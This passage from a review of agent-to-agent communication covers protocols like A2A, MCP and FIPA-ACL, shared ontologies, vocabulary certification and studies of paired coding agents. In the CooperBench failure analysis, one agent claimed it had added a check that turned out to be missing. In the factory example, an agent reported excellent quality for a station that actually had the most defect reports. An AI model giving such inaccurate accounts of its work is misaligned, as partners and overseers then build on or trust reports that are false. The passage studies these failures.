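Optional features cause less trouble when agents announce them. A purchasing agent can follow its order by asking for the task's state at intervals, by keeping a connection open for updates, or by registering a web address where the supplier's agent can send them. Remote agents don't have to support the last two, but their cards show whether they do, and an agent must return a specific error if a client requests notifications it doesn't offer. The purchasing agent can therefore choose a supported method before it sends the order.

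Handling of duplicate orders is less predictable. By default, the call that sends an A2A message doesn't return until the task ends or the remote agent needs something. Ghumare warns that this is a poor default for long jobs because the connection can time out. A purchasing agent that hears nothing back can't tell whether the supplier received its order. If it sends the order again, the supplier's agent may recognize the message ID and ignore the repeat, but the A2A Protocol specification makes this optional. A supplier that receives an order for 20 seals twice can therefore ship 40 and still follow the standard. Even a supplier that checks for duplicates relies on the purchasing agent to reuse the same ID.

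The second part of Ghumare's guide, the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0*, describes an operation new in version 1.0 that lists a client's tasks, so a client that has lost a task's ID can find it again. A careful purchasing agent could use the list to look for the first order before sending a second. That would be sensible, but it would only be a habit, because a client can send a message without checking the list.

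The specification also gives two conflicting rules for when the call that sends a message returns. The description of the operation says that it "MUST return immediately", but a later passage says that it must wait unless the client asks it not to. Ghumare's guide follows the later passage, which is more detailed and probably what the designers intended. A developer who followed the first rule might build a server that returns an unfinished task at once, and a client that expected to wait could mistake that task for the final answer.

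Earlier versions of MCP had a similar problem. They put "invalid arguments" in one category of error and "invalid input data" in another, although a date in the wrong format could reasonably be either. In *Input Validation Errors as Tool Execution Errors*, a proposal that MCP later adopted, fredericbarthelet (2025) complained that developers were implementing the distinction inconsistently and proposed putting both kinds of failure into one category. Unlike Wolski and colleagues' test, this case involved separate developers reading the same sentence.

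Machine-readable definitions can prevent part of this. The authoritative version of MCP's messages is a file of type definitions, and A2A has a similar file. Developers who generate their code from the same file will have the same field names. But the rules for behavior over time, such as when a call returns or what to do with a duplicate, are in English, and developers have to read them and write that code themselves.

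### What a stricter schema closes

The buyer's message is the best place for a stricter schema, because that is where the ambiguous date entered the exchange. An A2A message can carry structured data instead of a sentence, and the supplier could require data that fits a schema such as this:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "part_number": { "type": "string" },
    "quantity": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1 },
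    "quantity_unit": { "enum": ["single_seal", "box_of_10"] },
    "arrive_by": {
      "type": "string",
      "format": "date",
      "pattern": "^[0-9]{4}-[0-9]{2}-[0-9]{2}$"
    },
    "partial_delivery": { "enum": ["accept", "refuse"] }
  },
  "required": ["part_number", "quantity", "quantity_unit",
               "arrive_by", "partial_delivery"]
}
```

The supplier's agent no longer has to guess whether the buyer wants seals or boxes, whether 14 seals would do, or whether the deadline is for arrival. The date needs two lines, a pattern and a format. The pattern requires four digits, then two, then two, but doesn't specify which pair is the month. The "date" format refers to a published standard that puts the month before the day. Many programs that check JSON Schema ignore the format unless a developer tells them to enforce it, so the pattern ensures that a date with slashes still fails.

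A schema that keeps the slashes is much weaker. fredericbarthelet describes a flight-booking tool that accepts dates as two digits, two digits and four digits, separated by slashes, with a description that asks for the day first. If a model puts the month first, the tool could reject the date on 221 of the 365 days in 2027, because the day of the month is above 12 and can't be a month. On another 12 days, such as August 8, the order doesn't matter because the two numbers are the same. On the remaining 132 days, or 36% of the year, the tool would accept the wrong date. The sample dates in the proposal are 12/12/2024, 12/12/2025 and 08/08/2025, which are the same in either order, so a developer who tested a tool with only those dates wouldn't notice the problem.

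The proposal was about another limit of schemas. The flight tool accepts only future dates, and JSON Schema can't express that rule because the valid dates change every day. The tool's code can check the date, but when a server reported a failed check as a protocol error, the application intercepted the message and it never reached the model. According to fredericbarthelet, the coding tool Cursor typically supplied a date in 2024 when a user gave only the day and month, and then made the same failing call three times. MCP now classes such failures as errors in running the tool, which the application should pass on to the model with an explanation. That seems likely to help, although the proposal gives no figures for how often models then succeed.

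An error message can help correct only mistakes that a program can detect. If the purchasing agent misreads its user's request and enters 2027-04-05, the date is in the right format and in the future, so the supplier has no reason to reject it. Software could repeat the date to the user with the month spelled out. An MCP server can also ask the user for a date directly, through a form with a date field, as Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) describes.

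Stricter schemas can also force an agent to guess. If the user never mentioned partial deliveries, the purchasing agent still has to put "accept" or "refuse" in a required field, and the supplier will take the answer as the buyer's wish. With a third value such as "ask", the agent could say it doesn't know. Making the field optional also works if the schema's documentation states what an omission means, as the sample weather tool does for metric units.

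A schema can also include rules that apply only under certain conditions. If the buyer accepts partial deliveries, for example, the schema could require a minimum for the first one. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) proposal that widened the rules for tool schemas allows "if", "then" and "else" for this purpose. But complicated schemas take longer to check, and MCP advises developers to limit the depth of schemas or the time spent checking them, partly to prevent anyone from overloading a server with a malicious schema.

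MCP and A2A also differ in how easily a buyer can find such a schema. Every MCP tool must have an input schema, so a supplier that offered ordering as a tool would show the required fields to any agent that listed its tools. The schema may not be useful, though, because one that accepts any object is valid. Under A2A, the parties can define the fields of a purchase order in a published extension, which is an addition to the standard with its own web address. The client's request lists the extensions to use. This works only if both companies have adopted the same extension, and a buyer with ten suppliers might have to adopt ten different ones.

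Adding fields eventually stops helping. "Arrive_by" rules out a shipping date, but the seals might arrive at the factory gate on May 4 and reach the stockroom on May 5. The supplier could add fields for the place of delivery and the time zone, but the two companies would have to understand each new field's name in the same way.

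## Giving messages an agreed meaning

A travel agent who hears "Book a flight to Springfield" will ask whether the customer means Springfield, Illinois, or Springfield, Massachusetts. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses this request to show how two software agents can exchange a valid message and still misunderstand each other. The request can arrive intact, with text where the schema requires text, and the receiving agent can book a flight to the wrong state. A field for the state would prevent that mistake, but developers can only add fields for ambiguities they have thought of.

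Yuan, Lyu and colleagues rated 18 agent protocols on how well they handle delivery, form and meaning. Thirteen fully support transport (getting a message from one agent to the other), and about as many fully support schemas. Only three, including A2A, fully support clarification, which lets the receiver ask what a message meant. About a quarter fully support verification, a way to check that an interpretation or result is right. The researchers found no support for clarification or verification in MCP.

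These ratings come from reading specifications. They exaggerate the difference between MCP and A2A, since both now specify how to ask for more input. The agent still has to notice that it should ask, which is hard when a request looks complete, as the pump-seal order did.

When a protocol doesn't settle what messages mean, developers write their own rules into prompts and conversion software. Yuan, Lyu and colleagues regard this as a hidden debt, because other companies' agents don't have those rules. For example, two banks' agents might exchange lists of "non-performing loans" without any error, even though they count different loans as non-performing.

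### Performatives, beliefs and commitments

Researchers first tried to standardize the meaning of agents' messages in the 1990s. The best-known results were KQML (Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language) and its successor FIPA-ACL, from a standards body called the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents. Both build on the philosophical idea that speaking is a kind of action. Each message begins with a performative, a word such as "request", "agree" or "inform" that names the action. The table sets out the parts of one message, adapted from an example in FIPA (2002) with an ontology field added:

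| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Performative | request |
| Sender | i |
| Receiver | j |
| Content | j delivers box017 to (loc 12 19) |
| Language | fipa-sl |
| Ontology | warehouse-map |
| Label for the reply to quote | order567 |

Agent i is asking agent j to deliver a box. The content field describes the delivery, and the language field names the notation used in the content. An ontology is a formal vocabulary that defines the things in a domain and how they relate. The ontology here, "warehouse-map", would define "loc". Without that definition, 12 and 19 could be meters from a corner, or an aisle and a shelf. But the ontology field contains only a name. Fleming, Muscariello and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* that FIPA-ACL had no procedure for agents that didn't already share an ontology.

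FIPA defined 22 performatives in a formal logic of beliefs and intentions. Suppose j replies with "agree", and let α be the statement that j intends to deliver the box. Leaving aside any conditions that j attaches, the definition is:

Precondition: Bⱼα ∧ ¬Bⱼ(Bifᵢα ∨ Uifᵢα)

Intended effect: Bᵢα

Bⱼα means that j believes α. Bifᵢα means that i has a definite belief about whether α is true, and Uifᵢα means that i leans one way without being sure. Agent j may therefore send "agree" only if it believes that it intends to deliver the box and doesn't believe that i already has a view on whether it does. The message is meant to make i believe that j intends to deliver the box.

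The computer scientist Munindar Singh objected in the 1990s that nobody can check from outside whether an agent follows such a rule. If the box never arrives, i can't tell whether j lied, changed its mind or dropped the box on the way. Many programs also have no part that clearly counts as a belief. Chopra, Christie and Singh (2025) repeat the objection in *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols*, arguing that definitions based on beliefs don't suit agents from different developers, because these agents hide their internal workings. This is a serious problem for a standard, because nobody can show that an agent has broken the standard.

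Following the definitions can be awkward even for an honest agent. "Inform" has the same kind of precondition as "agree", so an agent may not inform its partner of something the partner already knows. Under a strict reading, j can't use "inform" to repeat the location back to i as a check. The definitions can also differ from the words' ordinary meanings. FIPA's "cancel" means only that the sender no longer intends the action, so a sender who wants the receiver to stop has to request that separately.

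Singh's alternative was to define messages by the public commitments they create. An offer commits the seller to supply the goods if the buyer accepts, and acceptance commits the buyer to pay. Both sides can work out who owes what from the messages, whatever either agent believes. Chopra and colleagues give the example of a "quote", which could be the last price on a stock exchange or an offer to sell. Only the offer commits the seller. For the pump seals, a protocol could define acceptance of the order as a commitment to deliver 20 seals by May 4. The buyer could then search its records for overdue deliveries using Cupid, a tool from Chopra and colleagues that turns commitments into database queries.

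The drawback is that someone has to define the commitments for each kind of message in each application, because a short list of general performatives can't specify them all. Chopra and Singh (2012), in *Agent Communication*, observe that the standard meanings are rarely adequate, so developers add further meaning and leave it undocumented. Even with commitments, the buyer and supplier still have to agree on what counts as delivery, and an agent can fully understand a promise and break it, as happens between coding agents that share a program. *Combining mental attitudes and public facts in an ACL semantics* also objects that commitments have no connection to an agent's reasoning. For example, a record that the supplier owes 20 seals doesn't make its agent plan to send them.

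KQML and FIPA-ACL never spread widely on the open web. Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues (2025), in *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI*, attribute this partly to a mismatch with the design of web services. FIPA agents held complex conversations in which each message depended on earlier ones, while web services favored simple, self-contained requests. An experiment called Agentcities also showed that agents that complied with the FIPA standard could still need side agreements to work together.

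FIPA required agents to implement only one of its 22 performatives, "not-understood". The most widely deployed FIPA platform, JADE, did not explicitly take the performatives' formal meanings into account, according to the *Jade Semantics Add-on Programmer's guide*, which describes extra software for that purpose. Many developers therefore probably used FIPA's message format while relying on their own sense of what "agree" and "inform" meant.

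### Shared names for things

An ontology can be useful without a logic of beliefs. *The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, 2026) describes a factory sensor with three names: TT-4201 for the process engineers, %IW64 in the machine's controller and ReflowZone4 in the production software. An AI agent that receives all three may treat them as three sensors. Agents can also introduce names of their own. On one platform with several agents, they could call the same place "S1", "CNC-Bay-1" or "North Machining Area". All three names were sensible, but only one matched the factory's records. Chethan calls the build-up of such differences between agents over time "semantic drift".

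Chethan's remedy is a shared file that gives each workstation one identifier and records details such as its failure codes and the certificates its operators need. When an agent calls a tool, software looks up the identifier in this file. If the identifier isn't there, the software rejects the call and returns the valid ones so that the agent can try again. Otherwise, the software uses the workstation's details to build the database query and labels the result with the file's version. All agents in a conversation have to use the same version.

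The need for agreed meanings became clear when someone asked an agent about defects at a factory's bonding station. The agent searched the database for "BOND-1", but the station's identifier was S4, so the search found nothing. The agent then reported that the station's quality was excellent, although it had the highest rate of defect reports on the line that week.

Chethan measured how often this happens by having the model Qwen3-32B answer 72 questions about simulated operations in six industries, from aircraft parts to warehousing. When the tools accepted any text as an identifier, the model invented identifiers in 31 cases (43%). It got correct results for only 14 questions, and the paper is inconsistent about what went wrong with the other 27. When the tools accepted only identifiers from the shared file, the model invented none and all 72 results were correct.

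This is good evidence for giving agents a list of permitted identifiers, but it is little evidence about the rest of the ontology. Chethan concedes that a plain list in the tool's schema would probably have prevented most of the invented identifiers. The experiment also doesn't show whether a shared file stops semantic drift, because Chethan had seen the drift on a different platform and tested only one model.

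The richer file matters when identifiers clash. S4 is the bonding station in the aircraft factory but the tablet press in the drug factory. An agent that confused the two factories would supply a valid identifier and get data about the wrong machine. Some protocols that Yuan, Lyu and colleagues surveyed, including the Agent Network Protocol, reduce this risk by linking terms to definitions at fixed web addresses. Two companies can then tell whether their agents mean the same thing by "product", provided both use the same address.

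Each of Chethan's files has at least 700 lines and took four to eight hours to write, after one to three days of research for an unfamiliar industry. Five of the six factories had only six stations, while a real factory may have thousands of pieces of equipment. The Semantic Web, a project that began in 2001 to label the web's contents with shared ontologies, required far more work. Petrova and colleagues explain that nobody had enough reason to take on the labeling. Narrower vocabularies did better, and by 2016 more than 31% of web pages used labels from one called Schema.org.

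A fixed identifier also can't show which thing a person meant. "The third station" might be the third in the production line or the third the factory installed, and both have valid identifiers. Chethan left such questions out of the experiment.

### Testing a vocabulary

Words such as "high-risk" are harder to define because they describe a judgment. One agent might tell another to flag high-risk cases, meaning any case that raises a concern, while the other flags only severe ones. In *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication*, Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues (2026) propose testing whether two agents apply a word to the same cases. They call this the stimulus-meaning model, after an idea of the philosopher W. V. Quine. The agents don't need to share an internal definition.

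Both agents see the same series of events, such as posts on a website, and judge whether each term applies. They can answer yes, no or neutral, and a public record stores every answer so that outsiders can check the result. Let k be the number of events on which both agents give a definite answer, and c the number on which one says yes and the other no. The observed contradiction rate is p = c/k. Because the true rate could be higher than the rate in a small sample, the test uses an upper limit known as the Wilson bound:

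u = [p + z²/2k + z√(p(1 − p)/k + z²/4k²)] / (1 + z²/k)

The value of z sets the confidence level and is 1.645 for 95%. A term passes if u is no higher than a chosen threshold and both agents have given definite answers often enough. For important decisions, the agents then use only the terms that passed.

With a threshold of 5% and 95% confidence, a term needs at least 52 comparisons to pass if the agents never contradict each other, and at least 87 if they contradict each other once. A rarely used term can therefore fail for lack of data. A term whose true contradiction rate is above the threshold has at most about a 5% chance of passing. That limit applies to each term separately, so if six terms were all just over the threshold, the chance that at least one would pass could be as high as about one in four.

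In the first of three studies, Schoenegger and colleagues simulated pairs of agents with six color words. They added random errors to the agents' answers, so even agents that gave the words identical meanings sometimes disagreed.

| How the agents' meanings compared | Disagreement using all terms | Disagreement using certified terms | Average number of terms certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 2.1% | 2.1% | 3.8 of 6 |
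| Different for some terms | 7.4% | 2.1% | 2.6 of 6 |
| Randomly different | 40.7% | 1.8% | 0.2 of 6 |

Certification reduced disagreement by 72% when some of the agents' meanings differed and by 96% when their meanings were random. But in 95 of the 100 runs with random meanings, no term passed. Rejecting every term was correct, since those agents shouldn't rely on each other's words, but it left them with no terms to communicate with. Agents with identical meanings lost more than a third of their vocabulary to certification and disagreed as often as before.

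The second study calculated how the threshold affects this trade-off. A stricter threshold leaves fewer words but makes them more reliable. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest a threshold of 2% to 5% where safety is critical and 10% to 20% for exploratory work.

In the third study, they trained two copies of a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to moderate content in different ways. Only "benign" and "sensitive" passed the test, while "harmful", "misleading", "spam" and "escalate" failed. Disagreement fell from 5.3% to 2.6%, but the second figure comes from only two terms and 50 events, so it probably reflects one or two disagreements. The remaining vocabulary is also poorly suited to moderators, who would need another way to tell each other that a post is harmful.

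Meanings can change after the test, for example when a developer updates one of the models. When Schoenegger and colleagues simulated such a change, disagreement on certified terms rose from 2.2% to 4.6%. Retesting the terms on new events removed the affected word and brought disagreement back to about 2%, but the average vocabulary shrank from 4.4 terms to 3.5. Letting one agent adopt the other's meaning and then testing the word again raised the average to 4.0. The agent that had given more definite answers kept its meaning, though giving more of them doesn't make its meaning better.

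The tests have to be repeated for every pair of agents, and ten agents make 45 pairs. The tests would also miss some misunderstandings. Two agents may agree on what "high" and "risk" mean but not on what "high-risk" means, or agree on ordinary cases but differ on a rare one that wasn't in the sample. An agent could also answer dishonestly. Even two agents that agree perfectly may not use a word as their owners do.

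### Questions built into the protocol

Fleming and colleagues propose a protocol that checks for ambiguity before an agent acts. First, one agent lists the vocabularies it supports, the other picks one, and both use that version for the rest of the conversation. Suppose the vocabulary requires departure and arrival airport codes and a date for a flight. If a user wants to fly from LAX to New York next Tuesday, the protocol software can fill in the departure airport. New York has several airports, so the software marks the destination as ambiguous and sends a question about that field.

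They tested this with two language models, Claude Sonnet and the weaker Gemma, on general-knowledge questions and flight requests. The models either had to guess, could ask a question, or had to check each field against a schema of possible values. A program with the right answers replied to their questions. The table gives the share of ambiguous requests that each model got right.

| Task and model | Had to guess | Could ask | Checked a schema |
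|---|---|---|---|
| General questions, Sonnet | 35% | 44% | 52% |
| General questions, Gemma | 25% | 28% | 38% |
| Flight requests, Sonnet | 0% | 67% | 72% |
| Flight requests, Gemma | 16% | 75% | 88% |

Most of the gain on flight requests came simply from being able to ask questions. Sonnet still scored 72% when Fleming and colleagues removed the list of possible values. A model can notice that a customer hasn't named an airline without having a list of airlines. The structured check still used fewer calls to the model, needing one where free conversation needed almost three.

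On general questions, by contrast, Sonnet averaged only 1.10 calls per ambiguous question when it could choose whether to ask, which suggests that it asked about one in ten. A version of the protocol that made a second call for every question, clear or not, scored 51% with the list of possible readings and 35% without it, barely above the 33% for guessing on the same sample. Models seem to be much better at noticing that something is missing than at noticing that a complete-looking sentence has two meanings, as a sentence containing the date 04/05/2027 does.

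For the general questions, someone had to list the possible readings in advance, which is feasible for New York's airports but not for everything a user might say. The replies were also unrealistically good, because real users misunderstand questions and sometimes give wrong answers. The protocol can also miss an ambiguity that its vocabulary doesn't cover. In the New York example, the software turns "next Tuesday" into a date without asking, although Fleming and colleagues had earlier cited that phrase as one an agent might misread.

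### The case for plain language

All of these methods take effort, and a developer might argue that language models have made them unnecessary. Petrova and colleagues describe a long shift in how agents interpret messages, from FIPA's formal rules to the Semantic Web's labeled data to what current models learned in training. A model can interpret "Temperature in celsius" in a tool's description without an ontology of temperature. In Madmoun and Lahlou's Stag Hunt, four models from different companies understood "stag" without agreeing on a code. Even the two moderation models, whose training was meant to make them diverge, contradicted each other in only 5.3% of comparisons.

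This is a strong argument against reviving FIPA's logic of beliefs. It also counts against the view of Chopra and colleagues that if agents are to share an understanding of their messages, "there is no alternative to specifying it explicitly", since agents often share one without a specification.

But plain language doesn't help with facts that are true only in one place. Qwen3-32B recognized the term "bonding station", but even a much stronger model couldn't have worked out from the question that this factory called it S4. A list of identifiers can be enough to fix this, without a formal logic. Double meanings, by contrast, will probably become less of a problem as stronger models detect more of them. For now, writing a short rule about dates or units is easier than relying on both models to request clarification.

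Better interpretation can't settle every dispute either. If a supplier sends a "quote" and the buyer accepts it, the buyer may think they have a contract while the supplier thinks it only reported a price. Both readings are valid English, so the companies need a rule about whether a quote binds the supplier, and for how long, before their agents start trading.

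## Written specifications and conversation in joint programming

When two AI agents write parts of the same program, tests can show whether they understood each other, because code built on clashing assumptions usually fails when it runs. Programming is therefore a good place to compare agents that follow a shared specification, which sets out what each part of the program must do, with agents that settle the details in conversation as they work.

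### Four levels of detail

Chacón Sartori (2026), in *The Specification Gap*, had agents write 51 small Python classes. A class combines stored data with functions that work on it, called methods, including a constructor that sets up the data. For each class, two agents each wrote half of the methods without communicating. Chacón Sartori told one to store data in lists and the other to use dictionaries, which file each item under a key such as a name. Neither could see the constructor, so they had to work out from the specification how the class stored its data. A program then combined the two halves and ran the tests. For comparison, a single agent wrote the whole class with the constructor visible and no instruction to prefer lists or dictionaries.

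The specification came in four levels of detail. At the third level, for example, "add to the job_listings list" became "Publish positions", which doesn't mention a list. The table shows the share of tests that Claude Sonnet 4 passed.

| What the specification contained | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full descriptions and examples of use | 88.6% | 58.2% |
| Full descriptions | 77.8% | 43.0% |
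| General descriptions | 66.0% | 36.5% |
| Names and inputs of methods only | 55.8% | 24.6% |

Removing detail lowered the scores of the single agent and the pair by about 33 percentage points each. Much of the detail therefore seems to have described what the program should do, which an agent working alone also needs to know, rather than how to make two halves fit together.

The examples mattered most to the pairs. Removing the examples from the specification lowered their score by 15.2 points, and removing the names of the data structures as well lowered it by another 6.5. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, the drops were 24.4 and 4.9 points. This makes sense because two agents that both use a dictionary can still disagree about its keys. An example that prints the stored data shows the keys, the entries and how they nest.

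### A list meets a dictionary

One of the classes, AssessmentSystem, keeps students' scores and has six methods and 31 tests. Working from the barest specification, the two agents wrote code that included these lines, slightly simplified:

```python
# From the agent that prefers lists
self.scores = []

# From the agent that prefers dictionaries
self.scores[("student 1", "math")] = 94
```

The first agent's line creates an empty list, and the second agent's line tries to store a score of 94 in it under a student and a course. That would work with a dictionary, but list positions must be whole numbers, so the program stops with an error. Each line makes sense on its own, but the combined class passed none of its tests.

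Agreeing on a dictionary would not have been enough to make this class work, because the agents had also made other mistakes. The first agent's method for adding a student takes an ID and a name, while the specification lists a name, a grade and a major. Both agents called the class "Unknown", so their prompts may have left out part of even the least detailed specification.

Chacón Sartori then asked another agent to merge pairs of clashing halves from 53 classes. Sometimes this agent also received a conflict report, a software-generated list of clashes such as a field that was a list in one half and a dictionary in the other.

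| What the merging agent received with the two halves | Tests passed |
|---|---|
| Names and inputs of methods | 52.7% |
| Names and inputs, plus a conflict report | 52.7% |
| Full specification | 88.9% |
| Full specification, plus a conflict report | 82.3% |

The reports didn't improve the results, although the software that produced them was usually right. In the main experiment, 29 of the 30 classes it flagged at the barest specification level failed more than half their tests. But the reports showed only that two halves disagreed, not which half was correct. For AssessmentSystem, adding the report to the bare specification cut the number of tests passed from 14 to 2. With the full specification and no report, the merging agent passed 30 tests, as many as an agent working alone.

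Chacón Sartori concludes that a full specification is enough to repair the damage. It was enough in this experiment, but the merging agent could ignore both halves and write the class from scratch. Its 88.9% result may therefore show only that one capable agent can write a class from a good specification, as the single agent's 88.3% on the same classes had already shown.

### Where the 30 points come from

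Even with the full specification, pairs in the main experiment scored 30 points below the single agent. Chacón Sartori interprets the gap as a loss from coordination that better specifications reduce but don't eliminate. Several features of the experiment also contributed to the gap.

One was the hidden constructor. In a further experiment with 50 classes, Chacón Sartori showed it to some agents and hid it from others. These are the scores with the full specification:

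| | Constructor shown | Constructor hidden |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 88.4% | 81.1% |
| Two agents | 70.8% | 59.3% |

The main experiment compared the top left cell with the bottom right and found a gap of 29.1 points. The gap was 17.6 points when everyone could see the constructor, so more than a third of it came from withholding the constructor. The constructor is a kind of written agreement that a project could easily have shared. In AssessmentSystem, it is a single line that creates an empty dictionary.

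The opposed instructions probably account for much of the rest. Chacón Sartori defends them as realistic, since companies give their agents different prompts. He also argues that the instructions can't have caused the gap, because it persisted when both agents saw the same constructor. But those agents still had the opposed instructions, so the experiment can't show how a pair would do without them. Two copies of Sonnet that weren't given a preference would probably have chosen the same structure more often, as copies of a model tend to do on simple choices.

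Pasting the two halves together also lowered the pairs' scores. When the specification gave only the names and inputs of methods, an agent that read both halves and merged them scored 52.7%, close to the 55.8% that a single agent scored at that level of detail in the main experiment. The merging agent closed most of the gap between pairs and a single agent with no change to the specification.

Haiku 4.5 had a similar gap of 25.5 points with the full specification, so the result isn't limited to one model. Both models come from Anthropic, though, and the experiment included no mixed pairs. The 30 points are best understood as the drop caused by giving agents opposite habits, hiding a shared decision and combining their work without review. They don't measure how much a specification could help agents that can see the same code and check the result.

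### Talking instead of specifying

A specification can settle a detail only if somebody thought of it in advance. Conversation might work better because agents can raise questions as they come up. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 652 tasks based on 12 open-source projects. Two agents start with separate copies of the same code, and each receives a description of a different feature to add. Neither sees the other's description, but they can message each other at any time. Software then merges their changes and runs the tests for both features.

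The features are compatible, and the researchers wrote a joint solution for every set to make sure. However, the features usually affect the same code, and the separate reference solutions conflict in 77.3% of tasks.

Pairs of GPT-5 agents succeeded on 28% of the tasks, and pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents on 26%. When a single agent had to add both features, GPT-5 succeeded on 48% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 47%. Researchers have seen a similar drop when agents that can solve mazes alone have to solve them together. Success also fell as groups grew. On a set of 46 tasks, it went from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

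These percentages may be too low for both single agents and pairs, because *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later excluded 183 of the 652 tasks as broken. If no agent could pass those tasks, the single agent would still have succeeded almost twice as often as the pair.

The agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages. Khatua and colleagues also ran the tasks without messaging to see what difference it made.

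| Model and method of merging | Success without messages | Success with messages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, ordinary merge | 13.9% | 20.4% |
| GPT-5, with automatic repair of conflicts | 27.9% | 27.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, ordinary merge | 12.3% | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with automatic repair of conflicts | 27.3% | 25.9% |

Messages helped the agents avoid merge conflicts, which occur when two people change the same lines and the merging software can't determine which version to keep. But simple repair software could fix many of those conflicts afterward, and when it was used, pairs that exchanged messages did no better than pairs that didn't.

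When an agent sent a plan in its first turn, 29.4% of pairs had a merge conflict, compared with 51.5% of other pairs. Conflicts were less frequent with early plans in seven of eight difficulty bands. However, the agents chose whether to send a plan, so some of the difference may reflect pairs that were coordinating well anyway.

### Where to edit and what to build

Khatua and colleagues explain the results by distinguishing two kinds of agreement. Agents were fairly good at agreeing on where each would edit, and pairs that avoided conflicts mentioned more line numbers than pairs that didn't. Agents were much worse at agreeing on what the code should do.

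In one task, two agents worked on Jinja, a Python library for filling in templates. Jinja has a filter that groups items, such as users by state. One agent had to add a "case_sensitive" option, which controls whether "CA" and "ca" count as different groups. The other had to add an option that reverses the order of the groups. Both options belonged in the same line of code, so a conflict was likely.

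The agents exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words, mostly about who would edit lines 1161 to 1230. The first agent made its option, case_sensitive, "off" by default to match another of Jinja's filters. The second agent added both options to its own copy, hoping to avoid a conflict, and reported that case_sensitive was "on" by default. Neither agent noticed the difference, and the task failed.

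Khatua and colleagues argue that one message stating the default would have prevented the failure. That message would have been a small specification, giving the option's exact name, type and default value. The agents could have sent it, but they used their channel to discuss the problem they had noticed. Their prompt may have encouraged this, since it included instructions to prevent merge conflicts by dividing the file into line ranges but nothing similar about default values.

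### Promises that a partner can't check

To find out why pairs failed, Khatua and colleagues read the records of 50 failed attempts and assigned each a cause.

| Cause | What went wrong | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | An agent knew its partner's plan but worked as if the partner would not carry it out | 42% |
| Commitment | An agent broke a promise, or made one that its partner could not verify | 32% |
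| Communication | The agents failed to exchange information, for example by leaving a question unanswered | 26% |

The shares are rough because they come from only 50 attempts, and the categories overlap. In one case, an agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that it had, but the check was missing from the merged code. Its partner had relied on the report and couldn't verify it, because each agent worked on its own copy of the code.

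When a partner can't tell a true report from a false one, it has no good response. It may believe a false report and build on code that doesn't exist, or doubt a true one and write the same code again. Khatua and colleagues suggest that doubt is common because developers train models to be wary of claims they can't verify. This wariness is sensible when a user might be lying but unhelpful when a teammate is telling the truth, and it could explain many of the failures in the "expectation" row.

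A promise is checkable if the partner or a program can determine whether the agent kept it. "I'll handle the invoice totals" is hard to check, but "The function get_total takes an order number and returns a whole number of cents" is easy to check because a test can call the function and examine the result. Singh's public commitments would record who made such a promise, but the partner would still need to see the code or run a test to know whether the agent kept it.

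Khatua and colleagues recommend that agents paste the exact first line of each shared function into their messages, agree on where new code will go, and test the combined program before declaring the work finished. The researchers did not test these remedies, but later experiments with newer models provide some evidence for them.

### The gap with newer models

Pairs of GPT-5.5 agents that could only exchange messages did no better than pairs of its predecessor. A follow-up report from the CooperBench project (CooperBench, 2026) gives them a success rate of 27% on a subset of the benchmark, against 51% for a single agent. When the two agents could also fetch each other's work through Git, a standard system for tracking changes to code, they succeeded on 56% of the subset. The subset has only about 50 tasks, and the report treats differences of up to 7 points as noise. On the full set, an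 earlier report (also CooperBench, 2026) gives a success rate of 51% for pairs with Git and 56% for a single agent.

A more organized team did slightly better than the single agent, scoring 61% on the full set. One agent led and combined the work, and both shared a task list and a folder for notes and unfinished code. The developers then removed one feature at a time on the subset. Without the folder, success fell from 31 of 50 tasks to 15 of 46, and without the task list it fell to 20 of 48. The folder may have helped because an agent could read its partner's code there rather than rely on a description of it.

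The team also had a written message protocol, in which an agent sends its partner a request of a stated kind and receives a number that links the reply to the request, much like the reply label in a FIPA message (ProKil, 2026, *docs*). Removing this protocol did no harm. The team passed 35 of the 50 tasks without it, and 62% of the full set. The protocol fixed the form of requests and replies but didn't specify what the agents should agree on. In another version of the software, switching it off made no difference because the agents' prompts had never mentioned its commands.

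Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, studied agents that work for different people and may not know about each other. In some tasks, both agents have to change the same piece of code. For instance, one person wants a list sorted without regard to capital letters and another wants it sorted in descending order. In other tasks, one agent's code has to use the other's. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.8 on 85 tasks:

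| Arrangement | Both change the same code | One uses the other's code |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both tasks | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two agents, aware but unable to talk | 26% | 60% |
| Two agents exchanging messages | 20% | 63% |
| Two agents exchanging messages, each shown the other's task | 56% | 83% |
| Two agents working one after the other | 54% | 77% |

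Even when each agent could run the tests for its own task, pairs succeeded on only 38% of the tasks that changed the same code. A single agent with all the tests succeeded on 98%, so the difficulty of the tests alone does not explain the pairs' failures. Six combinations of open-weight models and software showed the same pattern.

Unlike the pairs that Khatua and colleagues observed, these agents usually discussed the code that their two tasks shared, and 59% to 74% of conversations reached a concrete agreement. The problem was often timing. Recipients left about a third of the messages unread, and they read fewer than a quarter before making their first edit. A specification has an advantage here because an agent can read it before starting work.

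Showing each agent the other's task, or letting one agent finish before the other began, helped much more than messaging alone. In both cases, at least one agent could read a definite description of what its work had to fit. Working in turns gave the second agent the actual code, and for Opus 4.8 it cost about the same as working in parallel. But it would be slow for a large project, because every agent would have to wait for those ahead of it.

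### Exact messages and enforced rules

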